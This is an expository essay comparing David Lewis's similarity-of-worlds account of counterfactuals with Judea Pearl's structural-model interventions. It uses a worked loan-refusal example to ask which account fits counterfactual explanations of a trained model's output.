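# Lewis's miracles and Pearl's interventions: two accounts of counterfactual change, and which fits explanations of a model's output

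## What are we asking when we say the output would have been different?

A lender's software rejects a loan application, and the letter to the applicant says they would have been approved if their income had been higher. This explanation is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have been the case if something had been different. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such statements true, and two accounts stand out. The philosopher David Lewis evaluated a counterfactual at the possible worlds most like the actual one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl evaluated it by replacing an equation in a causal model, a set of variables with equations that give the values of some from the values of others. Lewis's approach is arguably still the most popular in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), while researchers in cognitive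 science and artificial intelligence have made heavy use of Pearl's.

Automated decisions have made the disagreement a practical one. The internal state of a modern machine-learning system can include millions of variables. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people a counterfactual instead of explaining that state. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. It is not obvious that the same counterfactual can do all three.

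### The parts of a counterfactual

In the letter's sentence, "had your income been higher" is the antecedent, the condition we suppose, and "you would have been approved" is the consequent, what would then have been true.

The grammar of a conditional affects which facts it holds fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses a familiar pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody certainly killed him. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence, a plain conditional, treats Kennedy's death as a known fact and leaves open only who killed him, while the second, a counterfactual, also leaves open whether he was killed. The sentence in the lender's letter is a counterfactual too, because the refusal is a known fact that the applicant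 has to set aside to consider it.

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since the antecedent can be true. A doctor might say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and might mean it as evidence that Jones did swallow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example but, like most of the literature, concentrates on false antecedents. The antecedent in the letter is false because it supposes an income different from the actual one.

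A possible world is a way things could have been, specified in every detail. The actual world is one of them. On the received view, as *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (Kment 2006) calls it, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds at all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. This raises a difficulty because a world in which the applicant earns more is also one in which the applicant has a particular bank balance, job and address, and the antecedent mentions none of these.

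Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1947 with an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if we assume that the room has oxygen, the match is dry, the wind is low, and so on, with no clear end to the list. We cannot keep all the other actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but found that he could not define the word without using further counterfactuals. The letter has the same gap, because to judge whether it is true, a reader must decide what happens to the applicant's savings when the income goes up, which the letter does not specify.

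The lender uses a trained model. The model is a fixed function, learned from data, that turns input features into an output. An input feature is one of the values that go into the function, such as the income stated on the loan application. In symbols, Y = f(X), where X is the collection of features and Y is the output. "Fixed" means that the function stays the same whatever the applicant does. A model of this kind is also deterministic, so the same features always give the same output.

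### Laws or earlier conditions

Determinism makes counterfactuals harder to understand. Suppose the laws of nature and the full state of the world at some early time together settle everything that happens afterwards. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would then have been the case if a reader had blinked once more than he did while reading a sentence. The distant past and the laws together entail the number of times he actually blinked. With an extra blink, at least one of them would therefore have been different, even though it is natural to think that both would have stayed the same.

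Dorr rejects both ways to escape the choice. The first is to accept that in a deterministic world every actual truth would still have been true had the reader blinked. Those truths include the fact that the reader did not blink, so the supposition would be contradictory. Yet people can reason about deterministic arrangements, for example by working out which dominoes in a row would have fallen. The second is to deny that whatever follows from things that would have been true would itself have been true. This principle does have problems with impossible antecedents ("if I were a poached egg") and, on Lewis's theory, with infinite sets of premises. But an extra blink is possible, and a finite number of laws is enough to generate the puzzle, so a weaker principle that avoids these problems still leads to the same choice.

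*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) states the dilemma for a deterministic world. If an event had turned out differently, either a law of nature would have been broken or the world would have started from different background conditions. Lewis keeps the past the same until shortly before the event and accepts a small miracle, a local event that violates the laws of the actual world but not those of the world in which it happens. Pearl replaces the equation for the variable in question with the supposed value and leaves the other equations and the background conditions unchanged. Defenders of backtracking, including Dorr, keep the laws and let earlier conditions differ.

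Von Kügelgen and colleagues put Pearl on the same side of the dilemma as Lewis, since an equation in a causal model plays the part of a law and Pearl overrides one. The grouping is fair as far as the dilemma goes, because both men hold the background fixed and allow a law to be broken. Pearl nevertheless presents his replaced equations as an improvement on Lewis's "elusive" miracles.

Doubting that the world is deterministic does not resolve the dilemma for the loan. As von Kügelgen and colleagues note, quantum indeterminism would not affect the point for deterministic models of the world. A causal model can be deterministic whatever physics turns out to be, because everything it leaves unexplained goes into variables whose values are set outside the model. The dilemma can therefore arise in a model with only two equations and three numbers.

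### The loan example

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, supply a case small enough to work by hand. An individual with an annual salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 applies for a loan, and a fixed deterministic predictor refuses it. In thousands of dollars, then, income is 75 and savings are 25. Two rules connect the quantities:

- savings := 0.3 × income + 2.5
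- the trained model approves when income + 5 × savings is at least 225

The sign ":=" means that income sets savings and not the reverse, so a lottery win would raise someone's savings without raising their salary. The factor of 0.3 comes from supposing that people who hope to buy a home save 30 per cent of what they earn. On an income of 75 that makes 22.5, and the remaining 2.5 stands for whatever else has affected this applicant's balance, perhaps a gift from a parent or cooking at home. Karimi and colleagues write this remainder as U₂, but their figures imply that it is 2.5. They also write the approval rule with the sign function, which does not settle what happens to a score of exactly 225. Their worked figures require that such a score earn the loan, hence "at least".

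The applicant's score is 75 + 5 × 25 = 200. That is 25 short, and the trained model refuses.

The lender built the approval rule. It is exact, and anyone with access to it can run it on as many imaginary applications as they like. The savings rule, by contrast, is a claim about how a person's finances work, and it could be wrong. It is certainly crude, because it ties a balance that people build up over years to a single year's pay and assumes that savings rise as soon as salary does. But it matters a good deal to the result, because the trained model gives a dollar of savings five times the weight of a dollar of income. Anyone who says what higher income would have done to the application therefore also has to say what would have happened to the savings.

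The antecedent "had your savings been 30" raises the dilemma even in this small case. With an income of 75 and a remainder of 2.5, the savings rule can only give 25, so either the rule failed for this applicant or at least one of those two inputs was different. Changing income doesn't force this choice, because the example has no rule for income and takes 75 as given. It would if someone added an equation that calculates income from the applicant's occupation, hours and schooling.

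### The form, the person and the history

We need to specify what a counterfactual changes before we can choose between breaking a law and changing the past. "Had your income been higher" could mean a change to the number on the form, the person's income, or the history that led to that income.

If somebody types a larger number into the income box on a loan application, the savings box still reads 25. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation in the same way, as a claim that the score would have been different if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". Their loan sentence is about the applicant's income, while their definition is about the values on the application, and the two are easy to confuse. The definition has the advantage that nobody needs to know what causes what in the applicant's life. They offer the comparison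 of a person who trusts Capricorns more than other people. It can be true that he would have trusted you less if he hadn't believed you were a Capricorn, even if star signs have little to do with honesty.

Two works on how algorithms treat personal data distinguish a record from what it records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), which concerns algorithms that run on databases, treats a change to one data point as a change to the value the algorithm receives, which affects neither the attribute behind that value nor any other input. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) makes the same distinction between a sensitive attribute and the input that represents it. If a person's race had been different, supposing that makes sense at all, their spouse, address and job would probably have been different too, and an inquiry into all that would soon lead away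 from the system under study. If we change only the input, however, the result is about the trained model only. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that when one feature changes and the others stay constant, a difference in prediction does not generally show that the feature causes the outcome in real life.

Suppose instead that the person changes, and the applicant really earns more. By the savings rule, the bank balance goes up too. The form changes only because an honest applicant reports the true figures. *Fair Enough?* (2023) has a parallel case in the origin that a job applicant declares on a CV. Changing the declaration alters how a recruiter perceives the candidate, but not the things a different true origin would have changed, such as education. Even the change on paper is hard to assess with human recruiters, since one has to know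 what the declared origin means to them socially. It is easier to assess with a trained model, because one can feed it the altered form and see the output.

Whether to ask about the form or the person depends on what the applicant wants. Someone whose salary a clerk mistyped has good reason to ask about the form, because the mistake is in the number entered there. Someone who plans to apply again next year needs to know about the person. Karimi and colleagues wrote with this second applicant in mind, and object that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Their subject is recourse, which is action a person can take in the world to obtain a better decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) still describes the separation of recourse from explanation as a key development in work on refused applicants.

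A higher income would have to come from somewhere. A promotion at the same firm might leave the applicant's habits as they were, while a better-paid job in an expensive city could use up the parent's gift and the savings from cooking at home, so the remainder would no longer be 2.5. Neither the form nor the savings rule determines which of these histories "had your income been higher" refers to. Wachter and colleagues touch on this when they suggest calculating a change in income together with a change in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possible world. Others have since built methods around changing the background conditions. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) both consider explanations that keep a causal model's equations and revise those conditions.

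These objects of change do not correspond one-to-one with Lewis's account, Pearl's account and backtracking. Lewis's small miracle could occur at the clerk's keyboard or in the employer's payroll. Pearl's replaced equation could be the one that copies the applicant's income onto the form, or one that determines the income itself. A backtracker who hears "had the form shown a higher income" may well reply that the most likely reason for a higher number on the form is a better-paid applicant.

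## How does Lewis decide what would have happened?

### The truth condition

Lewis's theory, set out in *Counterfactuals* (1973), starts from a similarity ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how much they resemble the actual one. Worlds can tie, but any two can be compared. The counterfactual "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. If A holds in no possible world, Lewis counts the counterfactual as true by default.

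This usually amounts to checking whether C holds at all the closest worlds where A holds. The longer wording covers cases in which no world is closest. Suppose the loan applicant's income, now $75,000, could have been any number above that, and smaller rises give closer worlds. Then no world is closest, because a rise half as large always gives a closer one. Lewis's condition still applies, and it makes "If your income had been higher, you would have been approved" false, because a rise of one dollar would have left the refusal in place. This is awkward for the lender, who can avoid the problem by naming a sufficient income in the letter.

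Several worlds where A holds may tie as the closest to the actual world. If C holds at only some of them, it is false that C would have held if A had, but true that C might have.

The answer depends on what counts as similarity, which can vary between speakers. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, borrow a pair of examples from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used catapults or atomic bombs? Either answer can be right, depending on whether the speakers hold fixed Caesar's knowledge of weapons or the weapons of the 1950s. Lewis allowed for such shifts, and the detailed ranking he later gave applies to the default reading of a counterfactual.

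### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine gave an apparent counterexample in his 1975 review of the book. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or at least we can tell the story so that it is. But our world has had no nuclear war, so a world where Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. If the closest world is the one that looks most like ours, Fine's counterfactual is false.

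Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that first impressions of resemblance are the wrong guide. He worked back from the counterfactuals people accept to a ranking that would make them true. Assuming deterministic laws, he proposed four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
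3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, calls these criteria "rigged" to give the right answer to Fine's objection. Lewis did openly design them to do so. A better test is whether they also work for cases he did not have in mind.

He compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

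- In the war world, everything matches our world until shortly before the pressing. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws. He presses the button, our laws hold from then on, and war follows.
- In the lawful world, Nixon presses the button and nothing ever violates our laws.
- In the fizzle world, the same extra neurons fire, and after the pressing a second small miracle breaks the wire before the signal gets through.
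- In the cover-up world, the second miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace of the pressing, so that the world is exactly like ours from then on.

The lawful world needs no miracle, but its history differs from ours throughout. If two worlds always obey the same deterministic laws and differ at one time, they differ at every time, so almost no part of the lawful world matches ours perfectly. The war world matches ours perfectly until the extra neurons fire. Lewis ranks perfect match above avoiding a small miracle, so the war world is closer to ours.

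The fizzle world only approximately matches ours, though a casual observer might not notice the differences. Nixon will write different memoirs, the wire has warmed up, and the movement of his finger has very slightly changed the pull of gravity in China. The fizzle world has one more small miracle than the war world, and that extra miracle adds only approximate similarity, which Lewis considers least important.

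The cover-up world regains a perfect match and keeps it for the whole future. Breaking the wire is not enough for that, so the second miracle also has to correct Nixon's memory, cool the wire, stop the vibrations from the click of the button and put back the displaced particles in China. That makes the miracle big, widespread and varied, and Lewis ranks avoiding such miracles above everything else. The war world is therefore the closest of the four, and Fine's counterfactual is true.

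Bennett points out in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that Lewis could also have answered Fine's objection by banning miracles at the closest worlds. Lewis did not want such a ban, because without miracles the whole past would have to differ.

### Why the past stays as it was

None of the four criteria refers to earlier or later times. Yet the war world shares our past but not our future, so counterfactuals about Nixon's button describe a changed future and, apart from the last moments before the pressing, an unchanged past. Lewis attributed this to a fact about our world that he called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event leaves many traces, and Lewis thought that many separate combinations of them would each be enough, given the laws, to determine that the event happened. For example, he thought that any small sample of a wave spreading out from a point determines what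 happened at the centre. Events seldom have so many separate sets of earlier conditions that each determine them. One small miracle is therefore enough to depart from actual history, but returning to it would require breaking the connection between the event and all its traces.

Lewis took this indirect route because he wanted to define causation using counterfactuals. Roughly, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. If the similarity ordering already relied on causes and effects, the definition would be circular. He also did not want his definitions alone to rule out causes that come later than their effects.

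This explanation depends on events leaving widespread traces. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, describes a case from Ryan Wasserman in which they don't. A sealed box contains a beetle and a button wired to the bomb. The beetle never touches the button, and something soon erases the whole box. If the beetle had bumped the button, there would surely have been a war. But the traces of the bump would have vanished with the box, so a small miracle in the wire could restore a perfect match with the actual world, and Lewis's criteria make that counterfactual false. Schaffer expects Lewis would have dismissed the case as far-fetched.

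### Small miracles and the transition period

A small miracle involves nothing supernatural. The firing of Nixon's extra neurons breaks our laws but not those of the war world. For Lewis, a fundamental law has no exceptions, so a regularity that fails in the war world is not a law there. A neuron firing is also ordinary in itself. As Pruss stresses, the extra neurons violate our laws because they fire without the physical conditions those laws require.

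The miracle comes a little before the antecedent. Nixon may be nowhere near the button when he would have to press it, so a miracle then would have to move his whole body there instantly. If a miracle happens earlier in his brain, he can walk over. The first criterion favours a miracle early enough to be small, and the second favours one no earlier than that. This leaves a transition period in which the counterfactual world already differs from ours but the antecedent is not yet true.

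People seem to assume a transition without noticing it. Holguín and Teitel, who call it a "ramp", imagine people in New York in early July who say that if they were at Wimbledon, they would be enjoying the tennis. Nobody would object that they would be bewildered or dead from crossing the Atlantic in under a second. The loan example involves a similar transition. For "had your savings been 30", the closest worlds keep the income of 75 and the actual balance of 25 until shortly before the application, when a small miracle, perhaps in a bank clerk's brain, leads to an extra 5 in the account. The score is then 75 + 5 × 30 = 225, just enough for the loan.

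A transition can be long. If Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have taken office that January, so ten months of the past would have been different. Pruss uses this example to illustrate Bennett's objection to Lewis that we do not usually think of the past as only partly settled. Pruss finds the objection weak because the more distant past stays fixed and the transition fits the way people imagine an antecedent coming about.

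He gives a more troubling example, in which Nixon did press the button, after a decision so close that it depended on one neuron, but a thousand independent Soviet devices along the cable cut off the signal. "If none of the devices had activated, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is plainly true. But it takes a thousand miracles to stop the devices and only one to stop the neuron. The closest world is therefore one where Nixon never presses the button and the devices have nothing to react to, so Lewis's account makes the counterfactual false. Adding "after Nixon pressed the button" to the antecedent fixes the problem, but ordinary speakers would not think they needed to add it.

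### Elga's egg

Lewis's explanation of the asymmetry works only if returning to actual history takes a big miracle. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) argues that a small one is often enough. In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot frying pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg is cooked. To evaluate "if Gretta had not cracked the egg", Lewis would consider a world where a small miracle before 8:00 makes her put the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga finds another world where she doesn't crack it by putting the miracle at 8:05. He keeps everything after 8:05 as it actually was, shifts a few molecules in the pan just before then, and uses the laws to work out what must have happened earlier.

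Elga imagines the cooked egg at 8:05 with the velocity of every particle reversed. Under Newton's laws, which he assumes for simplicity, the next five minutes would replay the previous five in reverse. The egg would uncook, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge on it and throw it back up into its shell. The laws permit this, but it requires such exact coordination that only a minute share of the microscopic states that look like a cooked egg in a pan lead to anything like it. These states are scattered in tiny specks and thin strands through phase space, the space of all possible combinations of positions and momenta. Almost every neighbouring state leads to an egg that sits in the pan and cools, and Elga argues that some of those neighbours differ only in a small group of molecules. The displaced molecules collide with others, the disturbance spreads, and the waves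 never form.

Reversing time once more gives the altered state at 8:05 a past in which nobody cracked the egg. The egg formed long ago in the pan as a puddle of rotten slime, gradually became fresher, and then warmed up. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but the memory and the tape arose through similar freak processes. One small miracle then makes the world match ours perfectly from 8:05 on.

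According to Elga, a world without the cracking already contains false traces of it before the miracle, and Lewis wrongly assumed that the miracle would have to produce them. So traces of an event, even together with the laws, do not establish that it happened. Elga expects the same to be true of milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping. His claim that a small, local change is enough is empirical, and he makes it plausible but does not prove it.

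If Elga's world is as close as Lewis's, it is no longer true that if Gretta had not cracked an egg, there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05. If the universe has more future than past, Elga's world is closer, because it matches the actual world perfectly over a larger region. Dohrn (2019) observes in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?* that, in that case, if Gretta had not cracked the egg, she would not have taken one out of the refrigerator at 7:55.

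Lewis's response, which Bennett reported, was that such "counter-entropic funnybusiness" should count against similarity as miracles do. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. It normally increases, but in Elga's world it falls as the slime turns into a fresh egg. In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), Dunn turned Lewis's remark into a criterion that counts violations of the laws of special sciences, such as thermodynamics, against similarity. He ranked it fourth, ahead of approximate similarity, which is too low to help if Elga's world has already won on perfect match. Dunn therefore declined to weigh a matching past against a matching future, but Dohrn shows that this is inconsistent with Lewis's ordering. Suppose a world that matches our past and a world that matches our future count as equally close to ours. A third world that matches slightly less of our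 past is less close than the first, yet it still counts as equal to the second. Lewis's ordering doesn't allow this, because a world that is less close than one of two equally close worlds must also be less close than the other.

Another reply is to count the past hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, as a fundamental law. David Albert's explanation of the asymmetry relies on this hypothesis, and *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2022) describes his explanation as the most influential one. In Elga's world, the region where processes run the wrong way gets larger the further back one goes, so a large part of the universe would have started in the wrong state. If the past hypothesis is a law, Elga's world violates it on a large scale and fails Lewis's first criterion. Dohrn thinks this could save Lewis's account, but only by accepting a strange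 law about the beginning of the universe and giving up laws that are symmetric in time.

Schaffer instead counts only facts causally independent of the antecedent towards similarity. Whether there is a cooked egg at 8:05 depends causally on whether Gretta cracked one, so matching our world on that fact doesn't make Elga's world more similar to it. Dohrn considers this the most promising reply, along with a similar one from Kment. But it uses causation to order worlds, which Lewis had taken care to avoid. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, as Lewis did, because the definition becomes circular. Schaffer accepts the circularity because he doubts that concepts have strict definitions and thinks that causation and counterfactuals can each help to explain the other.

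### The antecedents people choose

A defender of Lewis can also object to Elga's antecedent. "Gretta did not crack the egg" can be true in many ways, and people who say it have in mind an intact egg, not old slime. Pruss notes that Lewis meant his theory to cover negative antecedents, but he takes the objection seriously and so describes a case in which the antecedent is a positive event.

A steel ball hangs from a cable one metre above a rubber pad. Several torches cut the cable at once, and the ball falls and rebounds to 0.9 metres. Suppose that, shortly after the cutting, the ball had been at rest for an instant at 0.8 metres, and had not been any higher in the previous two seconds. An earlier miracle would have to cut the cable before any cutting tools were available, or rearrange the whole set-up in advance. A later miracle is easy to find. When the pad is most compressed, it stores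 about 90 per cent of the energy of the fall, and heat and vibrations hold the rest. If a miracle removes 22 per cent of the pad's energy at that moment and we run the laws backwards, the pad gives the ball 0.78 × 90, or about 70 per cent, of the energy it needs to reach one metre. Heat and vibrations give it another 10 per cent, so it rises to 0.8 metres. The closest world is then one that shares our future but has a different past.

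The same reasoning counts against Lewis's example of a spreading wave. If one part of the wave had carried less energy and every other part had stayed the same, the laws would imply that the event at the centre released less energy. The other parts therefore do not determine how much energy the event released.

Pruss's main objection starts from the fact that nobody would ask about such a ball outside a philosophy article. Most events that did not happen would take a large miracle, earlier or later, to bring about, and people rarely ask about those. They ask what would have happened if someone had decided differently, which requires only a small change in a brain. They are puzzled when no obvious process leads to the antecedent, as when Pruss asks how Queen Victoria would be spending her time if she were still alive. One joking reply is that she would be clawing at her coffin lid. Because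 people look for such processes only in the past, they select antecedents that a small earlier miracle could produce, and it would be a coincidence if a small later miracle could produce them too. Pruss concedes that Lewis's criteria may well give the right answers in most everyday cases, but he denies that they explain the asymmetry, because people already believe that causes come first when they choose their antecedents.

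Elga's result doesn't undermine that concession, although he finds small later miracles for something as ordinary as frying an egg. His method works by disrupting coordination, so it can remove an event from the past, but it doesn't show how to add a particular one, such as Nixon pressing the button.

### A bet on a coin

Lewis's 1979 criteria are for deterministic worlds, and he extended them to worlds with chance in a 1986 postscript. A simple betting example poses a problem for the extended criteria. *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* records that Michael Slote published the example in 1978 and credited it to Sidney Morgenbesser. In Schaffer's version, Lucky bets on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and he loses when it lands tails. Most people accept that if Lucky had bet on tails, he would have won.

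On Lewis's account, Lucky only might have won if he had bet on tails. A small miracle makes him bet on tails, and from then on the world differs at least slightly from ours wherever the effects of the bet can reach. The coin can land either way without a further miracle. A world where it lands tails keeps the actual result of the toss, while a world where it lands heads keeps Lucky's actual loss. Both worlds are approximately similar to ours in some respect, and neither is closer than the other.

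Slote accepted this verdict and rejected the intuition, arguing that a random coin might have come up differently. Schaffer replies that people do distinguish between cases, since they agree that if Lucky had swatted the coin in mid-air, he merely might have won. This seems to be because a swat affects the coin and a bet does not, so Schaffer's restriction to causally independent facts gives the expected answer here too. The intuition also weakens once people consider that the sound of Lucky's voice might disturb the coin, which is further evidence that it depends on their beliefs about causes.

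Noordhof tried to get the same result from probabilities. Schaffer objected that Lucky's chance of winning is one half whichever way he bets, so his loss is as independent of the bet as the toss is. Noordhof answered that we must first carry the toss over to the counterfactual world. Once the coin has landed tails there, a bet on tails wins with probability 1, so the loss is no longer independent of the bet. In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2022) argues against the inference behind these repairs, that the toss would have come out the same merely because the bet does not cause it.

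A causal model needs only one equation for the bet. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* uses a version in which you do not bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Let B be 1 if you bet on heads, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win, with the equation W := B × H. In fact, B = 0 and H = 1. Changing B to 1 while keeping H at 1 makes W equal 1, so you would have won. The calculation avoids Lewis's tie because the model's author had already decided that the bet does not affect the coin.

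## How does Pearl decide what would have happened?

In the coin bet calculation, we changed one variable, kept another at its actual value and applied an equation. Pearl's account turns this into a general method. It starts from a model that already contains claims about what causes what, so it doesn't need a ranking of worlds.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has three parts, which von Kügelgen and colleagues, following Pearl, write as M = (U, V, F):

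- U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values come from the model's equations.
- F is a set of functions f₁, …, fₙ, one for each endogenous variable. Each function gives an equation Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). Here PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the endogenous variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ for the exogenous variables that directly affect it.

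Once the exogenous variables have values, written u, the equations must have exactly one solution. They always do if no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. The loan example takes this form if we add the equation income := U₁. Then U₁ is 75 and U₂ is the remainder, 2.5.

An intervention that sets X to the value x, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The result is the submodel Mₓ. Pearl writes Yₓ(u) for the value that Y takes in the submodel when the exogenous variables keep their actual values u. The counterfactual "Had X been x, Y would have been y" is true in situation u exactly when Yₓ(u) = y. If X is a group of variables, the intervention replaces the equation for each of them.

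For "had your savings been 30", the new equation is savings := 30. Income still comes from U₁ and does not change, so the trained model approves the loan, as on Lewis's account. The submodel no longer contains the old savings rule, so there is no contradiction. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the intervention removes the arrows that point to savings. The change can therefore affect only what savings cause.

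Pearl's original definition requires the antecedent to give X a definite value. As Pearl notes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, this leaves out antecedents such as "had X been x₁ or x₂", whereas Lewis's definition covers antecedents of any logical form. It also leaves out "had your income been higher", which allows many different incomes, so the lender has to name one to apply Pearl's definition.

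### Three steps

The truth condition depends on the exogenous values, and usually nobody observes those directly. Pearl therefore evaluates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous values from the observed facts.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in the antecedent.
3. Prediction: solve the new set of equations, using the exogenous values from the first step.

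Pearl also describes the steps in terms of time. The first explains the past in light of the evidence, the second changes history just enough to make the antecedent true, and the third predicts what follows.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues work through a model with three equations:

- X := U_X
- Y := X + U_Y
- Z := X + Y + U_Z

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and want to know what would have happened had Y been 3. In the abduction step, the first equation gives U_X = 1. The second gives U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1, and the third gives U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The action step replaces the second equation with Y := 3. In the prediction step, X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. So if Y had been one higher, Z would have been one higher too, and X would have been the same. (A backtracking reading of the same question allows other answers for both.)

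Two other questions about Y = 3 are easy to confuse with this one. To compare them, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the exogenous variables are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first is what we should expect X and Z to be if we merely learn that Y is 3. This is conditioning, which leaves all the equations in place, so a high Y is evidence of a high X. Since X and U_Y have the same distribution and add up to 3, each averages 1.5, and Z averages 1.5 + 3 + 0 = 4.5.

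The second is what would happen if someone set Y to 3 in a new case, about which we have observed nothing. That replaces the equation for Y, so Y is no longer evidence about X. X averages 0 and Z averages 3. The average for Z matches the counterfactual answer only by coincidence. In the observed case, X was 1 above its average and U_Z was 1 below, and the two differences cancel in Z. If we had observed Z = 3 instead of Z = 2, U_Z would have been 0 and the counterfactual answer would have been 4, but the average for a new case would still be 3.

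Pearl ranks these three kinds of question on a "Ladder of Causation", with conditioning at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. Answering a question on a higher rung requires data or assumptions that the rung below does not. In this example the counterfactual has a definite answer because the observations determine every exogenous value. When they don't, the first step gives a probability for each possible combination of those values, and the third gives a probability for the consequent.

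### The firing squad

In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl applies the method to an execution. A captain signals if the court orders the execution, and two riflemen, A and B, fire if the captain signals. The prisoner dies if either of them fires. Both riflemen shoot accurately and obey orders, and nothing else is likely to kill the prisoner. The equations are C := U, A := C, B := C and D := A or B, where U is the court's order, C is the signal, A and B are the shots, and D is the death.

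The prisoner is dead. Would he have died if rifleman A had not fired? In the abduction step, we infer from the death that at least one rifleman fired, so the captain must have signalled and the court must have ordered the execution. In the action step, we replace A := C with A := false. In the prediction step, the order still stands, the captain still signals, and B still fires, so the prisoner still dies. The counterfactual "had A not fired, the prisoner would still have died" is therefore true.

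Only the court's order carries over from the first step to the third. We have to work out again whether the prisoner dies, because A's shot might have affected that.

The equation must be replaced because, if we kept A := C and supposed that A did not fire, it would follow that the captain had not signalled, so B would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived. Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to Pearl's definition in 1966 but did not delete the equation, and Pearl reports that they ran into unwarranted backward inferences of this kind. In 1960, the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had already proposed "wiping out" equations to represent interventions.

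Replacing A's equation also lets us distinguish what A's shot causes from what we can infer from it. Ordinarily, if we see A fire, we can conclude that B fired too. But if A decides to shoot without the captain's signal, the prisoner dies and B does not fire.

Pearl also gives a version with probabilities. Suppose the court orders the execution with probability p, and A pulls the trigger out of nervousness with probability q, independently of the order. Given that the prisoner is dead, how likely is it that he would be alive if A had not fired? He would be alive only if there was no order, in which case A must have fired from nerves. The probability of no order and a nervous shot is q(1 − p), and the probability that the prisoner dies is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The answer is the first divided by the second. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, that is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent.

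The evidence has made the two exogenous variables dependent on each other. Before we knew about the death, we could infer nothing about A's nerves from the order. Now, if there was no order, A must have been nervous. Storing all such dependencies can be impractical in a large model. In 1994, Alexander Balke and Pearl avoided the need to store them by using a "twin network", which joins a copy of the model for the actual world to a copy for the hypothetical one. The two copies share their exogenous variables.

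### Woodward's interventions

Pearl's definition does not mention what would have stopped rifleman A from firing. The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defines an intervention as a causal process, an idealised version of an experiment. Roughly, a process I is an intervention on X, for the purpose of testing whether X affects Y, if it meets four conditions:

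1. I changes the value of X, and the change is entirely due to I.
2. According to the hypothesis under test, this change in X would change Y.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

Suppose researchers give some patients a drug to see whether it helps them recover. If the patients know they are getting it and recover because they feel hopeful, the trial breaks the third condition. If the researchers give the drug to the healthier patients, the trial breaks the fourth. The exception in the fourth condition allows for a drug that works by killing bacteria. The number of bacteria affects recovery and differs between treated and untreated patients, but only because of the drug.

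Woodward's other example is a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both its reading and the chance of a storm, so the reading and the storms are correlated although neither causes the other. Changing the pressure would change both, so it would not test whether the reading causes storms. Woodward suggests choosing readings with a random number generator, moving the dial to each one and nailing it in place. The reading then no longer depends on the pressure, so we would expect its correlation with storms to disappear. The nail physically breaks the connection that Pearl would break by deleting an equation. A natural process that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention, so no person needs to be involved.

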